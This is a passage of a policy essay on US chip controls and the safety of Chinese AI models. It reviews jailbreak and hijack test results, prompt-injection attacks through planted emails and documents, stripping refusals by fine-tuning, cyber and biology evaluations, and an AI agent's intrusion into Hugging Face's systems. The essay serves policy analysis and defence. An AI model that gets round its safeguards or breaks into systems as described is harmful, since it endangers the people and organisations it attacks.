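| OpenAI gpt-oss-120b (high effort) | Open | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| OpenAI GPT-5 (high effort) | Closed | 4.2% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Closed | 5.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-Next (September 2025) | Open | 5.8% | 4.2% |
| Qwen3-235B (July 2025 version) | Open | 9.2% | 17.7% |
| Qwen3-235B (April 2025 version) | Open | 30.0% | 63.5% |
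| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Open | 26.7% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Open | 30.0% | 39.6% |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 26.7% | 30.2% |
| xAI Grok 3 mini | Closed | 50.0% | 76.0% |

These are small tests, so differences of a few points mean little. The larger differences help separate several possible causes of weak safeguards.

OpenAI's gpt-oss has open weights and did at least as well as the company's closed models. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) rates it about level with the closed o4-mini at resisting known attacks, though worse at stopping users from overriding a developer's instructions. Ticong reports that the American models in CAISI's evaluation, which included gpt-oss, complied with 5% to 12% of harmful requests. A lab can therefore train a model to refuse such requests and still publish its weights, but people can later remove that training from gpt-oss as much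 as from a Chinese model.

A Chinese lab can quickly make its models more resistant to attack under the controls, as Alibaba did with Qwen3. The model's score under attack improved from 63.5% in the April version to 17.7% in the July version. The US blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China for most of that time. Alibaba is less short of chips than DeepSeek, but its supply is unlikely to have improved enough in three months to explain such a large change.

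Two versions of DeepSeek-V3.2 differ even more. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), from a safety group in Beijing, found that the ordinary version gave harmful responses in 9.6% of adversarial tests, while V3.2-Speciale, an experimental version built for difficult reasoning, did so in 45.3%. DeepSeek made both under the same chip controls. Its choices about what to teach each version seem to have mattered much more than how many chips it owned.

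The 2026 results for Z.ai are mixed. In CAISI's assessment, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 clearly malicious hacking requests, even under the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved developing working exploits without openly malicious wording. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones.

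GLM-5.2 was harder to hijack. CAISI tried 31 public attacks, using planted emails, calendar entries and documents, and none succeeded. Against attacks that an automated system refined over many attempts, the model held out longer than other open models but not as long as closed American ones. Z.ai made a model this resistant despite having been on the US export blacklist since January 2025.

Part of the American advantage in these tests comes from how CAISI ran them. It ran GLM-5.2's published weights on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai may use on its service, but tested the American models with their companies' filters switched on. That comparison is fair for judging what a criminal could do with a downloaded model, but it understates how well Z.ai protects its own service and is a poor measure of Z.ai's overall effort on safety.

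Other tests of open models have found similar weaknesses. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that safeguards barely interfered with its evaluations of recent open models, although DeepSeek-V4-Pro occasionally refused. CAISI reports that it and UK AISI also found that the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop the model from attempting offensive hacking.

### Companies with plenty of chips

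Companies with plenty of chips have also released models with weak safeguards, which suggests that scarcity isn't the main cause. Google makes its own AI chips, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as badly as DeepSeek-V3.1 in the Beijing tests. xAI has built some of the world's largest chip clusters, and its Grok 3 mini had the worst scores in the table. Later models from both companies did better. Grok 4 scored 5.2% under attack, and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro scored 3.1% in a single trial.

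xAI's problems go beyond one model. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team at the company and found "gaping holes" in its tests for dangerous abilities. They also criticized it over reports of people using Grok to make sexual images of minors.

The Cognitive Revolution argues that OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of the American lead in safeguards, and that the rest of the American industry is only slightly ahead of China's. The Index partly supports this. Z.ai and Alibaba scored higher than xAI overall, and higher than both Meta and xAI on current harms, but Google and Meta scored well above the two Chinese labs on risk assessment.

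In China, Alibaba has far more compute than Z.ai, but their overall scores differ by only 0.01. Labenz did get the impression that big technology companies take safety more seriously than startups. These companies have more chips, but they also have more money, and they have established businesses that a scandal or an angry regulator could damage. China Chatbot found that every lab on the trip, including those with a lot of compute, had a similar attitude of dealing with problems later.

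Mistral is the best case for the scarcity argument, since it has much less compute than the leading American labs and finished last in the Index. But the Index also found that Mistral's leaders regularly play down the most serious risks of AI. If they don't take those risks seriously, the company has little reason to test for them, even with more chips.

### Rules, experience and being behind

Chinese regulation better explains where the labs put their effort. A company needs approval to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public, first from provincial officials and then from the Cyberspace Administration of China, which keeps a register of approved services. The Cognitive Revolution reports that companies deal with this agency weekly and sometimes daily. In 2023 the government held up chatbot launches for about six months while it wrote the rules.

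These rules apply to the service, not to the published weights. If another Chinese company builds a product on a downloaded model, that product needs its own approval. Labenz's contacts also pointed out that nobody can run a model with trillions of parameters on a laptop, so most people will use it through a company's service. Regulating the service is a reasonable way to protect ordinary users in China, but it does little to stop a well-funded criminal group abroad from renting servers and running the model without any filter.

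Regulators also focus on information security and political content, and pay much less attention to biological weapons or loss of control, according to Graylin and colleagues. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that a major state-affiliated think tank ranks loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seems unlikely to happen soon. The same think tank found that most coding models lack sufficient safeguards against misuse for hacking.

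The labs do find compute for the safeguards that regulators demand. Labenz saw several Chinese chatbots begin to answer a sensitive question, then delete the answer and refuse. That requires a second system to check what the model writes, and running it uses compute that a company short of chips would rather save. Chinese companies run it anyway because they need permission to operate. If Beijing required tests for biological and cyber dangers before a lab could publish weights, the labs could probably find the compute for those too.

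Inexperience also limits safety testing at Chinese labs, though less than it used to. Concordia's database shows Chinese researchers publishing a couple of papers a month on the safety of advanced AI in 2023 and 50 to 60 a month by mid-2026. All of this growth came after the chip controls began, and most of it is in universities, because China has no equivalent of the independent nonprofits that built much of the field in the United States and Britain. A lab can use the published tests, but it still needs people who know how to run them and managers willing to delay a release over the results.

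Moonshot's staff came closest to blaming the controls directly. Technicians there told China Chatbot that safety research was "overrated" and that the company's limited compute left little need to study the dangers of superintelligence. They may have meant that Moonshot had too little compute to do such research, or too little to build anything that dangerous. If they meant the second, scarcity still reduces safety research, but only because the staff see less to worry about.

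Companies that trail the leaders often reason that if models like theirs were going to cause a disaster, the leaders' models probably would have done so already. Labenz thinks Chinese startups see their position much as Meta did when it released its Llama models, each about a year after OpenAI had offered something similar to the public. CAISI estimates that the best Chinese models are about eight months behind the best American ones, so Chinese labs can reason the same way.

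OpenAI could watch for misuse and ban users, but nobody can do that for a downloaded model, which weakens this reasoning. The leading labs have also stopped giving everyone access to their strongest models right away. Anthropic at first offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, so a Chinese lab that matches it could not count on a year of public use having already revealed the dangers.

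Chip denial probably weakens safety testing mainly by giving Chinese labs an excuse not to do it. If the controls keep them several months behind OpenAI and Anthropic, they can justify leaving the testing to those companies. More chips would remove that excuse but might not lead to more testing, since xAI had plenty of chips and still did little.

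## Have the controls driven Chinese labs away from shared safety commitments?

Chip denial could also weaken safety through mistrust. If Chinese labs and officials think Washington uses safety as a pretext for holding China back, they may ignore sound American advice, refuse to sign commitments alongside American labs, and avoid talks about dangers both countries face. A lab could react this way even if it had plenty of compute.

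### The mistrust argument and a reply

Some American researchers call the chip controls a safety measure because they think the world is safer when fewer organizations can build very powerful AI. In "Why We Shouldn't Call Export Controls 'AI Safety,'" Zilan Qian objects that this label hurts the cause of AI safety in China. The controls hurt China, so a Chinese researcher who hears them called "AI safety" has reason to be wary of the next proposal called that, whether it is a testing standard or a limit on open weights. According to Silicon Ranch's reply, *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, Qian also describes Americans who assumed that Chinese colleagues would support the controls.

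Such suspicion is easy to find in China. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain Chinese technology. State media might say this even if officials did not believe it, because it is a convenient way to resist American requests.

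In Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Fudan University scholar Cai Cuihong wants China and the United States to exchange methods for testing models and reporting incidents, but writes that China would not accept "being folded passively into" frameworks that the United States defines alone. A Chinese lab that shared this view might adopt an American safety practice but refuse to sign an American document.

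Silicon Ranch replies that some organizations can restrict Chinese labs while others engage with them. The US government and RAND work on export controls, and the evaluator METR and Beijing's Concordia AI work with Chinese labs. Chinese researchers can come to trust METR whatever they think of the Commerce Department. The essay adds that Chinese companies have their own reasons to avoid a disaster, so it is condescending to assume they will do nothing about safety without Western help.

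The two jobs overlap more than this suggests. CAISI, for example, is part of the department that writes the chip rules. Anthropic, one of the labs most closely associated with safety, published a report on May 14, 2026, warning that Chinese labs could use loopholes in the controls to catch up. Presidents Trump and Xi were meeting in Beijing that day, and Fudan University mentioned the report in its review of the summit. A Chinese official who hears the same company ask for both safety cooperation and tighter chip rules can reasonably wonder whether the two requests have the same purpose.

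Silicon Ranch also concedes that controls meant to stop China from developing frontier models "unnecessarily hamper engagement." The essay suggests that Washington could block chip sales to China but let Chinese companies rent chips widely, with checks for dangerous uses. Washington did nearly the opposite in 2026, when it loosened the rules on selling H200s and then restricted renting.

### What labs, scientists and the state have done

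If the mistrust argument is right, Chinese participation should have fallen as the controls tightened. For the labs, we can test this only against later changes to the controls, because the first safety commitments that Chinese and American labs could both sign came after the controls began in October 2022.

| Year | US chip policy | Chinese labs | Chinese scientists | Chinese state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
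| 2023 | October: controls on more chips | November: Alibaba and Tencent attend the Bletchley summit | October: first International Dialogue on AI Safety | November: signs the Bletchley Declaration |
| 2024 | December: controls on high-bandwidth memory | May: Z.ai signs the Seoul commitments. December: 17 companies sign Chinese commitments | March: agree on "red lines" with Western scientists | May: Geneva talks with the US. November: joint position on nuclear weapons |
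| 2025 | January: Z.ai blacklisted. Spring: H20 sales halted. August: H20 sales approved | September: DeepSeek publishes a safety report on R1 | February: launch of CnAISDA. July: Shanghai risk framework | February: signs the Paris summit statement. July: proposes a global AI body |
| 2026 | January: H200 rules loosened. November: limits on rented chips | November: Concordia AI publishes tests that DeepSeek commissioned | April: 57 papers on frontier safety in one month | May: agrees to an AI dialogue with the US. September: agrees to an incident channel |

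The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are the closest thing American and Chinese labs have to a shared promise. Sixteen companies signed at first, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and xAI. Each promised to publish a framework defining which risks from its models would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that level.

Z.ai, then called Zhipu, was the only Chinese company among the sixteen original signatories. Two other Chinese startups, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined later. Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, DeepSeek and Moonshot did not sign. The chip controls don't explain this split well, because they restricted all of these companies.

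In December 2024, the month Washington restricted high-bandwidth memory, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, signed safety commitments from China's AI Industry Alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, have testers try to make their models misbehave, protect their data and infrastructure, and be more open about what their models can do. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) put these commitments in its headline. The Chinese text largely resembles the Seoul text but lacks its strongest promise, to hold back a model that is too dangerous. Foreign labs did not sign the Chinese version, so DeepSeek and OpenAI have made similar promises in separate documents.

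Z.ai is the best candidate for a lab that US controls drove away from shared safety commitments. It agreed at Seoul to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025, and the Commerce Department put it on the US export blacklist less than four weeks before the summit. Z.ai still had no published framework in July 2026, but Mistral, which made the same commitment and was never blacklisted, got a worse grade for safety frameworks in that month's AI Safety Index. Z.ai also answered the American survey behind the index, which a company that had turned against American safety groups would probably have ignored.

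DeepSeek has become more willing to let outsiders test its models. It paid Concordia AI to assess a version of V4 Pro. Concordia's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that Concordia designed and ran the tests, that the two parties fixed the fee in advance, and that DeepSeek could not veto the findings. The assessment came out on November 26, a week after the new limits on rented chips took effect, though DeepSeek must have ordered it earlier.

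Other Chinese labs took safety measures in the same months. Headlines in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* for September and October 2026 mention a new safety department at ByteDance, a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, and limits on the help Moonshot's Kimi will give with hacking. Thorbecke (2026) concludes in *The AI arms race has a new front* that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a secondary concern.

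Chinese and American scientists kept meeting after the chip controls began. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University started a dialogue on AI in October 2019, three years before the first controls, and had held twelve rounds by 2026, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026). It is one of the few channels that met both before and after the controls. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading researchers from China and the West, held five sessions starting in October 2023. At the Beijing session, participants agreed on five red lines, including that no AI system should copy itself without human approval.

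Private foundations pay for the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, which may be why it survived. China Focus contrasts it with cooperation on climate change, which depended on support from the two presidents and shrank when the first Trump administration withdrew US support. This fits Silicon Ranch's point about different organizations, but only for researchers whose governments let them meet. Xiao (2026) says in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that opportunities to meet have become increasingly limited and that some researchers worry about future travel if they take part.

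In February 2025 a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, describes it as China's self-declared counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, its leaders include the former diplomat Fu Ying and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The association has limited resources. Some of its members have direct ties to the government, so it is partly a scientific body and partly a state one.

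That July, Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models, the most capable ones. It sets red lines for outcomes that developers should never allow and yellow lines that give early warning. Shanghai AI Lab then used software from Britain's AI Security Institute to test models for dangers such as deception and help with biological weapons. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the results were similar to his own company's findings.

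These researchers don't reject an idea just because it is Western. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* describes academics, journalists and company researchers in China who follow foreign debates closely and pass ideas on to regulators.

### Did engagement fall or move?

The Chinese state has put more effort into venues it leads. Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative on October 18, 2023, one day after Washington expanded its chip controls. The initiative opposed technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures," an obvious reference to American policy. Beijing must have written it before seeing the new rule, but the 2022 controls had already been in place for a year.

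China also signed the Bletchley Declaration two weeks later. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that in July 2025 China proposed a global organization for AI cooperation, which it has since launched in Shanghai. China had wanted more say in international rules long before the chip controls, so it would probably have built something like this anyway. The controls gave it a grievance it could use to attract other countries.

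American decisions also kept China out of shared venues. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) point out in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that Washington and its partners left China out of the network of AI safety institutes they launched in November 2024. At the Paris summit the following February, China signed the joint statement, while the United States and Britain refused. China still took part in some international work, including nominating a member of the expert panel for the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio (2026) chairs.

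The labs' preference for Chinese commitments is more simply explained by their need to stay on good terms with China's industry ministry than by mistrust. The secretariat of the AI Industry Alliance is at CAICT, a research institute under that ministry, and the labs gain much more from pleasing the ministry than from pleasing the hosts of a summit in Seoul.

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at Carnegie, adds in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Chinese labs already have so many legal obligations that they don't take on voluntary testing for frontier risks. American labs have historically had few such obligations and put more effort into voluntary work. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* that Chinese developers also focus less on when human-level AI will arrive. That makes a promise about catastrophic risks less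 of a priority for them.

Chinese labs have mostly made their safety promises domestically, and the controls probably had little to do with that choice. A domestic promise can make a Chinese model just as safe as an international promise would, if the lab keeps it. But it does less to reassure an American competitor, which is not part of the agreement and may never learn whether the lab kept it.

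### What the paper counts measure

Concordia AI's 2026 report on AI safety in China found that Chinese researchers published 57 papers on frontier safety in April 2026, compared with about 36 in June 2025. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) gives both numbers, and they match the rise of "roughly 60%" that Thorbecke quotes from the report:

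57 ÷ 36 ≈ 1.58

This compares two single months, and monthly counts vary by chance. If papers appear independently of one another, the two counts are compatible with true growth of about 4% to 140%. The longer trend is more convincing. Concordia's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 papers a month in the half year before May 2024, so output almost quadrupled in a little over two years, during which Washington tightened the chip controls several times.

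The rise is good evidence that the controls did not stop Chinese scientists from taking up the subject, but as with the counts of efficiency papers, part of it may just reflect the growth of Chinese AI research as a whole. It is also weak evidence about companies, since 20 of the 28 key research groups Concordia identified are at universities. Shanghai AI Lab alone helped write about a tenth of the papers.

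### Evidence from the government talks

The best direct evidence that the controls did harm is an account by Julian Gewirtz, who was senior director for China on President Biden's National Security Council. He told ChinaTalk that Beijing at first gave American proposals for AI safety talks "a cold shoulder," partly because of its unhappiness with export controls and the growing competition in AI. Beijing later agreed to talk because it saw little downside and thought other countries expected the two powers to lead. The controls were still in force at that point, which suggests that they delayed the talks rather than prevented them.

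Those talks took place in Geneva in May 2024 and went badly. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks. Singer, who works with Sheehan at Carnegie, writes that the Chinese side sent foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander also report that the discussion drifted into politics and trade. These are American accounts, but China's foreign ministry reported that its delegation had formally objected to US restrictions on Chinese AI. The controls therefore took up time in a meeting about safety. They may also have influenced whom Beijing sent, although it often puts diplomats in charge of talks with Washington.

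The two governments then held no formal talks on AI risk for two years, though Biden and Xi did affirm in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. After January 2025 the obstacle was mostly in Washington. Gewirtz recalls that the new Trump administration mocked AI safety and did not want a dialogue. It was in office for about 16 of the 24 months between the Geneva talks and the May 2026 summit. Gewirtz thinks the administration changed its mind because of Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability alarmed governments that spring.

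Trump and Xi agreed to restart the dialogue in May 2026. Washington had loosened its rules on H200 chips in January, which may have helped. But Beijing agreed even though a US House committee was, according to Fudan University, advancing a bill to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. That summer the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions against Chinese AI companies after Moonshot released Kimi K3. In September the two countries still agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and to hold the next round of talks in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

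The incident channel could be useful if, for example, an AI agent attacks a bank by mistake and the other government has to decide whether the attack was deliberate. But it may go unused. During the 2023 dispute over a Chinese spy balloon, the US defense secretary tried to reach his counterpart on an existing crisis line, and the Chinese military did not connect the call. Kimmel cites this example in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* and notes that China also suspended several dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. Disputes unrelated to chips can therefore end safety talks too.

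Kimmel, a former US diplomat, wants export controls to stay in the economic channels where the two governments already discuss them. But the safety talks have used those channels too. The teams discussed AI in September during consultations on economic and trade issues, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), and Bessent announced the proposed alert system. If the same officials handle tariffs, chips and AI incidents, it will be hard to keep a dispute over chips from affecting the rest.

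Chinese officials have become more willing to discuss losing control of AI. A state-affiliated think tank had earlier ranked it a medium-to-low priority. In November 2026, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay came after four years of chip controls, but the abilities of the new models are a much more likely cause of the warning than the controls.

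Beijing takes the danger seriously but has not accepted American remedies. When Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei proposed in September 2026 that the leading developers slow down together, China's foreign ministry called the idea "fearmongering" and state media called it a "Cold War playbook," according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee 2026). Amodei has long argued for strict chip controls, so the mistrust argument predicts this reaction. But Trump also opposed a slowdown, and a country that is behind has reason to reject one no matter who proposes it.

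There is much less evidence about the labs themselves. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Moonshot's technicians have spoken about their lack of compute without refusing to cooperate with Americans. No Chinese lab leader appears to have cited the controls as a reason for rejecting a safety commitment. Xiao, deputy director of a security research center at Tsinghua University, writes that Liang and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, have both recently spoken in public about the need for safety evaluation.

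### Should Washington trade chips for safety?

If the controls do make Beijing less cooperative, Washington could offer to relax them in return for safety measures. The Diplomat's *Striking a Balance* (2024) raised this possibility around the time of the Geneva talks, and argued that a credible Chinese commitment to reducing AI risks would remove many of the reasons Washington gives for the controls. The deal would also give Chinese labs something they want in exchange for safety work that might slow them down.

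In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) opposes any such bargain. He argues that nobody has worked out how to keep increasingly powerful AI safe, so progress requires people who really want to solve the problem, and a government that treats safety as a concession will work on it half-heartedly. If Chinese officials want to discuss only chips, Sheehan thinks the Americans should walk away.

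Sheehan's alternative is "AI safety in parallel." Each country reduces the risks from its own models out of self-interest, whatever the other does, so neither has to trust the other's promises. The two governments also share some of what they learn about testing for dangerous abilities. Sheehan would accept a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, even if an adversary used it. Talking about testing would also let each side judge whether the other understands the risks, since officials who have worked on a problem can usually answer detailed questions about it.

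How strong Sheehan's objection to a bargain is depends on what Washington asks for. Labs could easily promise on paper to "take loss of control seriously", but it would be harder to fake something outsiders can check, such as a published test before each release. Labs can do such work without much enthusiasm, as the filters that Chinese regulators require show. So far, none of Washington's conditions on H200 sales concerns the safety of the buyer's own models.

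A more practical difficulty is that the labs would gain from a deal, but Beijing would have to make it and may not want the chips enough to do so. It discouraged purchases of the H20 even when Washington allowed them.

In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire, a former Biden administration official, draws the opposite lesson from the same mistrust. McGuire expects Beijing to negotiate in bad faith and thinks that only maximum pressure through export controls can change its position. Beijing did return to talks in 2026 after years of controls, but this gives McGuire's claim little support, because Gewirtz's account suggests that Washington had been the reluctant party.

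Xiao agrees with Sheehan that the two countries should work on narrow, shared problems, but doubts that they can ignore the rest of the relationship. Xiao writes that Washington asks to discuss common dangers while expanding the sanctions and export controls that treat Chinese AI as a threat. Xiao also criticizes Beijing for not saying what it wants from the talks. The agreements of May and September suggest that American restrictions don't stop the two governments from setting up a dialogue. They are weaker evidence of whether Chinese experts will speak frankly in the talks, which Sheehan's plan requires.

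Xiao advises both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a round of talks. Washington's limits on rented chips took effect on November 19, in the month the two countries had set for the next round.

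## Do cheap, openly published models make a catastrophe more likely?

A lab can't take back a model that people have already downloaded, even if it promises to test its next one more carefully. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among them.

A low price and open weights create different dangers. An attacker can afford to try more targets if a model is cheap to run. If its weights are public, the attacker can keep a copy permanently and run it without any company monitoring its use.

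### Cheap attacks and rules based on compute

Britain's AISI tests models on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company's network. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the price of a 100-million-token run at about $85 for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An attacker with $10,000 could pay for about 120 such runs with Opus, 220 with GLM-5.2 or 8,400 with V4-Pro.

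V4-Pro's attempts were less useful, because it got less far than Sonnet 4.5, a second-tier American model released seven months earlier. A fairer comparison uses shorter tasks that V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both solved every time. At advertised prices, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

An intelligence agency or a ransomware gang can easily pay $12.50. The saving matters more to someone who wants to attack thousands of small businesses, each with little worth stealing. Epoch AI estimates that prices are falling about 13-fold a year across the whole industry, so Chinese labs are only part of the reason for the decline.

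Efficient training also weakens rules that use compute to identify dangerous models. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and gives its developer extra duties, if training it took more than 10^25 operations. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, points out that smaller open models can fall below this threshold and still be capable enough to misuse.

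The simple formula puts DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training compute at 9.7 × 10^24 operations, 3% below the threshold. DeepSeek's own fuller count for V3 was about an eighth higher than the formula's, and a similar correction would put V4-Pro above the threshold. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, a lab could match a model at the threshold eight months later with 5 × 10^24 operations, and the presumption would not apply to the new model. Regulators could lower the threshold, but that would also cover more harmless models.

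### Why nobody can recall published weights

A company that runs its own model can read requests, block some of them, ban customers and withdraw the model. It can do none of this with copies that other people run. The only protection built into those copies is what the model learned in training, such as refusing dangerous requests.

More training can undo that habit. Gomes cites experiments in which Qi and colleagues weakened the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with as few as ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. GPT-3.5 Turbo is a closed model, and they trained it through a service that lets customers adapt it, so closed models can have this weakness too. But OpenAI can inspect what customers upload and close their accounts. Moonshot can't do either to someone who has downloaded Kimi K3.

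AISI calls the result "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse." How long a model stays dangerous depends on the kind of attack. A downloaded model doesn't get better at hacking on its own, and software companies will gradually fix the flaws it can exploit. Defenses against a new pathogen improve much more slowly, so an old model could stay dangerous for longer in biology.

### What Kimi K3 could do

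*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is the most careful public test of a leading Chinese model's hacking ability. UK AISI and CAISI released it on July 23, a week after Moonshot launched K3 and four days before the company published the weights.

One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The testers give the model a flaw, and it tries to turn the flaw into an attack. It earns partial credit for steps such as making the program crash or reading and changing memory it should not be able to access. The highest level is arbitrary code execution, which means the attacker can run any code on the target.

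The other test, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. The model starts with access to the network. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the exact scores for ExploitBench.

| Measure | Leading US models, average | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
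| Flaws that led to arbitrary code execution | 20 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 |
| Steps reached in The Last Ones | 28.5 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 |

K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten tries, while the two most reliable closed models did so six and seven times. Ten tries is a small sample, so K3's true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If it is 10%, an attacker who makes ten attempts has a 65% chance of at least one success:

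1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

Attackers would probably be less successful against a real network, because the simulated one has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and an attack route built in by its designers. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended companies by itself once someone has given it access to the network. That could lead to a lot of ordinary crime, but it is far from a global catastrophe.

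The institutes ran the American models with their companies' safeguards switched off, so the table compares the models' abilities, not how much help a criminal could get from them. The public versions of the American models block many hacking requests, whereas K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. For a request that Anthropic's filters reliably block, K3 would be more useful to a criminal even though it is less skilled.

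The institutes could also run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot was hosting K3, and their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone. Shen (2026) notes in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the institutes did not name the American models.

K3's large deficit is reassuring only for a short time. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed one of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has measured. If the four-to-seven-month gap holds, an open model should match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026.

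AISI cautions that its results can't predict whether open models will repeat that jump. But on August 14, three weeks after the K3 results came out, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai considered the model so capable of finding and exploiting flaws that it delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls.

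### Biology

There is less public evidence about biology, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its hacking tests. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that leading models outperformed PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. It also put open models four to eight months behind closed ones in general ability, so the best open models may well have matched those results in biology by now.

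The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* (2026) reports that the nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology and hacking tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's dual-use biology tasks, which could help either a vaccine researcher or a weapon maker. But CAISI saw it decline some sensitive biology questions, so it has some safeguards, though they don't seem to cover much.

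Even with help from a model that scores well on these tests, people would still need materials, equipment and practical skill to make a biological weapon. The model could probably help most those who already have some training but would otherwise get stuck. There are few such people, but an engineered pathogen can spread from a single release, so biology is a more plausible route from an open model to a global catastrophe than attacks on small companies.

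### How open models help defenders

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. OpenAI later traced the intrusion mainly to an internal research model that it had been testing with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face's staff wanted AI to help them review more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker.

The victim's staff first tried leading closed models, but these refused because the records contained real attack commands, which triggered safeguards meant to stop attackers. The staff then finished the job by running GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, on their own machines, which also kept sensitive evidence away from any outside AI company.

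Daniel Commey, who describes the case in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, suggests two ways to get the same help without publishing a model. An AI company could let approved emergency teams use a less restricted version, or a large organization could keep a private model ready on its own servers. Both would suit a hospital network or a power company better than a volunteer who maintains widely used software. Hugging Face itself recommended keeping safeguards on hosted models and a self-hosted model as a fallback.

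Open weights also help safety researchers, who need to look inside a model to study how it works. Some research by AISI's Model Transparency team requires weights. University researchers can do this kind of work on Kimi K3 but usually not on Claude.

Another argument is about dependence. An article in Just Security points out that most governments, universities and startups will never be able to build a leading model, and many can't afford to rely entirely on closed ones. If Washington shut down American open models, these users would turn to Chinese ones. Gomes adds that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer the chips AI needs. If a few companies provide all the advanced AI, one company's mistake or one government's order can affect everyone at once, as happened to foreign users of Claude in June.

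Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools spread widely. That is a good reason not to ban open models, but it doesn't show that every model should be open. Most of the benefits come from having some capable open models that suit most work, which doesn't require a lab to publish its most dangerous model as soon as it is ready. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* opposes a ban but argues that developers of open models should have to reduce foreseeable risks.

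### When does withholding a model delay attackers?

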